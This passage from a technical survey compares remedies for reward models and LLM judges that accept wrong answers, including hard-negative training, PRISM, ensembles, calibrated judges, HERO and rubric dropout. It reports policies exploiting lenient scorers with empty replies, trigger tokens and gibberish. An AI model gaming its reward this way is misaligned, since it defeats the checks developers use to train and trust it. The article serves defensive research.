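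With the 1% target, the reward models accepted only 2% to 15% of right answers. On MATH-500, moving from the 5% target to the 1% target cut the Qwen PRM's TPR from 54% to 15% but raised its precision only from 64% to 70%. InternLM2, a weaker reward model, stayed at about 20% precision because it could hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones at either threshold.

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, measured the same trade-off for AceMath-7B-RM. They used three generators to collect 750 answers to 250 mathematics problems whose answers are hard for a program to check. The last column of the table assumes that one output in ten is right.

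| Threshold | FPR | TPR | Wrong share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.4% | 91.7% | 82% |
| 3 | 33.5% | 84.2% | 78% |
| 5 | 23.9% | 73.8% | 74% |
| 7 | 18.1% | 62.4% | 72% |

These rates confirm the doubts about AceMath's FPR of 2.0%, which was measured on right answers with altered numbers. That test accepted any score above zero, a more lenient threshold than any in the table. If both groups used the same raw scores, AceMath accepted wrong answers from real generators more than 20 times as often as it accepted the altered answers, although the harder problems may explain part of the difference.

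### Training on hard negatives

A developer can retrain the scorer on hard negatives, which are wrong outputs that it tends to accept. Unlike a new threshold, retraining changes the scores.

To make judges less likely to accept empty replies, Zhao and colleagues trained new ones with hard negatives. They had GPT-4o-mini answer 20,000 questions and kept only the first sentence of each answer, which usually announces what the solution will do. They labelled these sentences as wrong and added them to the 160,000 verdicts that had trained Multi-sub RM, an earlier judge. None of the sentences matched the ten empty replies in their test. According to Gupta and Joshi, the new judges accepted 0.1% of those replies.

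Most of that improvement came without the truncated answers. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model accepted 12.6% of the empty replies, while Multi-sub RM, which was not trained on them, accepted 1.1%. Adding the truncated answers as hard negatives made the clearest difference on NaturalReasoning, where the acceptance rate for a blank space fell from 11.5% to 0.1%. On that benchmark, the new 7-billion-parameter judge still accepted a lone colon 2.9% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter version accepted a comma 5.1% of the time.

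The smaller judge still agreed closely with people on 500 ordinary answers (a kappa of 0.90), so it probably didn't start rejecting many correct ones. But all the hard negatives came from the beginnings of solutions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that phrases typical of endings, such as a claim to have verified the result, need separate study.

They also didn't train a policy against the new judges. Li, Wu and Liu trained one against a different hardened judge, as Gupta and Joshi report. They first searched for tokens that made judges accept wrong answers, and found some that raised the FPR above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. This is an upper bound, since more realistic tokens at the end of an answer fooled Llama-based judges 27.5% to 58% of the time and Qwen and Gemma judges at most 23% of the time.

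Fine-tuning a judge to reject the tokens already identified cut the mean number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 over ten random seeds. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, because a few collapsed runs had produced a large share of the total. On two datasets, the fine-tuned judges prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused.

A fresh search still found tokens that the hardened judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The policies hadn't exploited these tokens, but a more capable policy, or one trained for longer, might. A developer should therefore repeat the search after hardening a judge and report the acceptance rate for the new tokens, since the rate for the old ones mostly reflects what the judge learned during hardening.

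### Training a process reward model on comparisons

Plausible wrong steps are harder to collect than empty replies. Agrawal and colleagues blamed the leniency of PRMs on training that scores each step separately, using data in which most steps are right. Their alternative, PRISM, compares two possible next steps after the same partial solution. With *x* as the problem, *c* as the steps so far, and *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ as the right and wrong next steps, it minimises

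$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,c,s^{+}) - r(x,c,s^{-})\big)$$

The loss is 0.69 whether both steps score 0.9 or both score 0.1, so the model can't reduce it by approving everything. Under the usual training, approving everything would make the model right about most steps.

Human labels in PRM800K gave about 26,000 pairs. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues used a later step from the same solution as the wrong choice in each pair. For example, a step that states the root of a quadratic equation may be true, but it comes too early if the equation hasn't been simplified yet. This method produced about 220,000 pairs without new labels.

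Training started with pairs that the PRM already separated clearly and moved on to closer ones. Agrawal and colleagues discarded pairs in which the PRM scored the wrong step higher, because they thought these were too hard to learn from. Those pairs include some of the PRM's worst false positives, so a method that could learn from them might lower the FPR further.

The table shows results for single steps on PRMBench, starting from a Qwen PRM.

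| Training | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.3% | 95.4% |
| Added pairs, each step scored separately | 67.0% | 94.0% |
| Comparisons, human-labelled pairs only | 61.1% | 92.4% |
| The same, from easy to hard | 60.6% | 92.8% |
| PRISM (comparisons, added pairs, easy to hard) | 47.1% | 87.3% |

The large drop in the false positive rate required both the comparisons and the added pairs. For every 100 wrong steps and 100 right steps, PRISM rejected 22 more of the wrong ones and 8 more of the right ones. PRISM also had the better trade-off at other thresholds, so a stricter threshold doesn't explain the result. It still accepted almost half of the wrong steps.

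Agrawal and colleagues then used each PRM as the reward for training a policy with 1.5 billion parameters. The policy scored 31.16% on GSM8K with the original PRM and 42.5% with PRISM. The higher score may only mean that accuracy fell less during training with PRISM. Gupta and Joshi cite a policy of the same size whose GSM8K accuracy fell from 71.11% to 31.16% with a PRM as its reward. If this is the same run and 71.11% was the starting point, training with PRISM also lowered the policy's accuracy, from 71.11% to 42.5%.

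### Penalising disagreement

Scorers trained separately tend to agree on familiar outputs and differ on unfamiliar ones. A selector can use several scorers, called an ensemble, and penalise candidates on which they disagree:

$$\text{score}(y) = \bar r(y) - \lambda\, u(y)$$

Here *r̄* is the mean of the ensemble's scores, *u* is their standard deviation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose three reward models give one candidate scores of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, and give a second candidate 1, 3 and 6. The second has the higher mean, 3.3 against 3.0. With λ = 0.5, the penalized scores are about 2.95 for the first and 2.1 for the second, so the selector picks the first.

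Scores learned from comparisons have no fixed zero, so a model that scores everything two points higher than the other models do would appear to disagree with them. Subtracting each model's average score over the candidates for a question removes this offset.

An ensemble takes several times as much compute to train and run, and the penalty can make it reject a correct answer written in an unusual form. It also can't catch an error that every member makes.

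Errors also overlap among LLM judges. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges carry about two independent votes. For *n* votes with the same correlation ρ between each pair, the usual formula for the equivalent number of independent votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Nine votes worth only two independent ones imply a correlation, ρ, of about 0.44 between judges. At that level, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/ρ, or about 2.3, independent votes. If nine judges each accepted 20% of wrong outputs independently, a majority vote would accept only 2%. Correlated judges reduce the FPR much less, and voting lowers the ceiling if it raises the FPR by a larger factor than the TPR.

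Better ways of combining verdicts may recover some of the loss. In the nine-judge study, such methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. In another study, a method that accounts for shared causes of error beat majority voting on most benchmarks and kept two known empty replies from being accepted. According to Gupta and Joshi, neither group tested its methods on a policy in training.

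### Penalising distance from familiar outputs

A single reward model can also help detect unfamiliar outputs. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for ordinary responses from the generator. They subtracted the network's prediction error from the reward, because the error is larger on unusual responses. This method needs no correctness labels and only two more passes through parts of the model.

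They drew up to 512 candidates per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. They trained the penalty network only on GSM8K responses but also tested it on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy with 512 candidates.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
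| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, selection worked best when it ignored the reward and picked the most typical response. The penalty helped there largely by outweighing a reward that made selection worse, so it might help less with a better reward model. On GSM8K, where selection by reward alone peaked at 79.3%, drawing fewer candidates would also have avoided most of the loss.

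Yu and colleagues report accuracy, so the penalty's effect on the FPR is unknown. In principle, the penalty should do little about a wrong answer written in the generator's usual style, and it could cause a correct but original solution to be rejected.

Distance and disagreement can also rank the same models in opposite orders. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of the language model Qwen3-14B on preference data based on GPT-4's ratings, with increasing pressure to stay close to the original model. Three small reward models then scored the versions' answers. From the least to the most constrained version, the answers' average distance from the reward models' training data fell from 0.175 to 0.163, while the reward models' disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.09. The most constrained version would therefore receive the smallest distance penalty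 but the largest disagreement penalty.

This is weak evidence of a general pattern. The differences are small, and two unrelated measures would rank three versions in exactly opposite orders one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues also seem to have measured distance before the final stage of training and disagreement during it. They conclude that the constrained versions moved away from the training data, which contradicts their own measurement.

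The result shows that a developer can't assume the two signals are interchangeable. The developer can use labelled outputs to choose between them, since a useful signal should be higher on false positives than on correct answers.

### Keeping the scorer current

A policy in training soon produces outputs that were not in its scorer's training data. The most direct response is to label new outputs and retrain the scorer, as in the Atari experiments, where persistent exploitation appeared only when the feedback stopped. This requires new labels at every round.

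Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old labels instead. They retrain the reward model at intervals on its original pairs of responses, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write. If π₁ is the model that wrote the pair and πᵢ is the current policy, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y^{+})\,\pi_i(y^{-})}{\pi_1(y^{+})\,\pi_1(y^{-})}$$

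If the policy is now three times as likely to write the better response and twice as likely to write the worse one, the pair counts six times as much.

Long responses can make these weights extreme. If each of 200 tokens becomes 5% more likely, the probability of the whole response rises about 17,000-fold, and a few such pairs could dominate training. Raising the weight to a power below 1 limits this. A power of 0.1 turns 17,000 into 2.7, but then the method corrects for only part of the change in the policy.

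Ackermann and colleagues report that their reweighting method beat standard training on summarising and chatbot tasks. But reweighting can only emphasise examples that exist. If no labelled response consists of just an opening brace, reweighting can't teach the reward model to reject that response. The method therefore suits gradual drift better than a sudden exploit, and its effect on the acceptance of wrong answers has not been measured.

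A scorer might also stay accurate without retraining. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested a judge from their own company, FuturixAI. The judge estimates the probability that an answer is correct without seeing a reference answer. They averaged its output over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then adjusted the result with two parameters fitted on 1,024 labelled answers from other models.

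The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics for 100 steps, using this judge to provide the reward. Throughout training, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the answer key provided the reward and 72.8% with random rewards. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average, but the judge also did well when the researchers compared its probabilities with accuracy at each level of confidence. The average difference was 0.074, about half that of an ordinary judge built on the same base model.

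The run was too short to show that the judge is safe to train against. It produced 25,600 responses with one random seed. The policy that exploited a verifier with gibberish had probably written about 3.7 million responses before its reward surged.

The judge did worse on 1,758 problems that the policy usually failed. Its probabilities averaged 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepted 9% to 10% of wrong answers and 65% of right ones, so about 42% of the answers it accepted would be wrong. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting the two parameters on about a hundred labelled hard answers. Refitting would correct the probabilities, but neither it nor a new threshold would improve the judge's ranking of the answers. Only 74% of the programs that the judge gave a probability above 0.9 were correct, perhaps because it never runs them.

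### Adding an independent check

If a reference answer exists, a program can check the final answer against it without a learned scorer. Tao and colleagues tried three rule-based checkers on the same 750 answers they had used for AceMath. The checkers' false positive rates were 0%, 0.3% and 1.6%, but they accepted only 68%, 10% and 39% of the correct answers, respectively.

A learned scorer can recover some of these rejected answers, but it can also raise the FPR. If the scorer rechecks the answers that the rule rejects, the system accepts any answer that either of them accepts. Adding AceMath with a threshold of 7 to the best rule-based checker in this way would raise the FPR from 0% to 18.1%. If both must accept an answer, the FPR can't exceed the lower of their two FPRs, but the system rejects more right answers.

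Gupta and Joshi cite two second-chance systems that improved a trained policy by 2 to 3 points. One added 6% to the time per training step, and the other about 26% to the training time. Both address false negatives but create a new way for false positives to occur.

Tao and colleagues instead use the rule to limit what the reward model can do. Their method, HERO, separates the responses to a question into those that the rule accepts and those that it rejects. Within each set, it rescales the reward model's scores so that *m* runs from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The reward is then

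$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha m & \text{if the rule rejects} \\ 1-\beta + 2\beta m & \text{if the rule accepts} \end{cases}$$

If α + β < 1, a response the rule rejects cannot outscore one it accepts. With both set to 0.1, rejected responses score between −0.1 and 0.1, and accepted ones between 0.9 and 1.1.

This protection disappears when the rule rejects every response in a group. GRPO's usual advantage divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so differences of 0.1 matter as much as differences of 1, and the reward model alone determines what the policy learns. This risk may be tolerable, because Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which using a PRM only for such groups avoided the reward hacking seen when the PRM supplied every reward.

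On tasks with answers that are hard to check, a policy trained with HERO scored 66.3%, compared with 57.1% for one trained with the rule alone and 54.6% for one trained with the reward model alone. An LLM judge graded these tests, so its false positives may have affected the scores.

For code, the independent check is a test suite, and improving the worst suites first can save work. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, 16 sample programs per task were enough to predict where weak tests would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of those false positives. Other researchers hardened the graders for tool-using agents, which cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering success on the tasks. Repaired tests need checking against a known correct program, because in another study 61.9% of the repair tests that LLMs wrote wrongly rejected the reference solution.

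Formal proof can replace the answer key for some mathematics. In another study in the survey, a policy earned rewards for its most common answer only if a program could prove that answer in Lean. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained with the true answers. The pipeline's precision was only 84.5%, probably because a proof verifies only the formal statement, which a model wrote and could get wrong.

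### Varying the rubric

Medical advice and other open-ended tasks often have no answer key or proof. If developers score these tasks with a rubric, they can make it harder to exploit by changing which criteria count. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly leaves out about 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. All responses to the same question are scored on the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. An easily satisfied criterion, such as "well-organized", then no longer adds to the policy's reward at every step.

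In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged Qwen3-8B's responses during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, graded the same responses for comparison. On science questions, leaving out half the criteria cut the share of criteria that only GPT-4o-mini marked as met from 37.3% to 29.5%, and raised the score Claude gave from 50.4% to 57.4%. The changes were smaller on medical questions, where the share fell from 40.4% to 37.2% and Claude's score rose from 28.2% to 30.1%. Leaving out criteria needs no extra calls to the judge and hardly changed the training reward.

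Those shares seem to count all criteria, met or unmet. Dividing them by the share that the stronger judge considered unmet gives a rough false positive rate. For science, this rate fell only from about 75% to 69%, so much of the improvement came from responses that met more criteria, and the judge remained lenient. Dropout slowed the decline in quality but didn't stop it. By step 600, the stronger judge's score had fallen 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout.

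If several criteria are nearly the same, dropping them independently usually leaves at least one in place. With three such criteria, a 50% dropout rate removes all of them only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which further improved the stronger judge's scores.

### Matching remedies to causes

Most evidence for these remedies covers only one kind of error. Gupta and Joshi found just seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. In the table, "untested" means none of the studies discussed so far reports a result for that combination.

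| Remedy | Unfamiliar or empty outputs | Plausible wrong outputs | Policy in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold from labelled wrong outputs | Untested | Held FPR near 1% or 5%, but accepted only 2–54% of right answers | Untested |
| Truncated answers as hard negatives | Acceptance of empty replies fell from 1.1% to 0.1% | Agreement with people stayed high; separate effect on FPR untested | Untested |
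| Fine-tuning on known triggers | New triggers still passed 8.75–31% of the time | Untested | Prevented eight collapses |
| PRISM | Untested | FPR on steps fell from 69% to 47% | Higher accuracy than with the original PRM, for one small policy |
| Combining LLM judges | Stopped two known empty replies | Little gain when errors overlap | Untested |
| Distance penalty | Raised GSM8K accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% with 512 candidates | Separate effect untested | Untested |
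| Reweighting old labels | Can't help without similar examples | Untested | Better summaries and chatbot replies |
| Calibrated judge | Untested | Accepted 9–10% of wrong answers to hard problems | Reward within 0.06 of accuracy for 100 steps |
| Rule combined with a reward model (HERO) | Untested | Effect on FPR untested | Higher accuracy than with either alone |
| Rubric dropout | Untested | Untested outside training | Wrongly credited science criteria fell from 37% to 30% |
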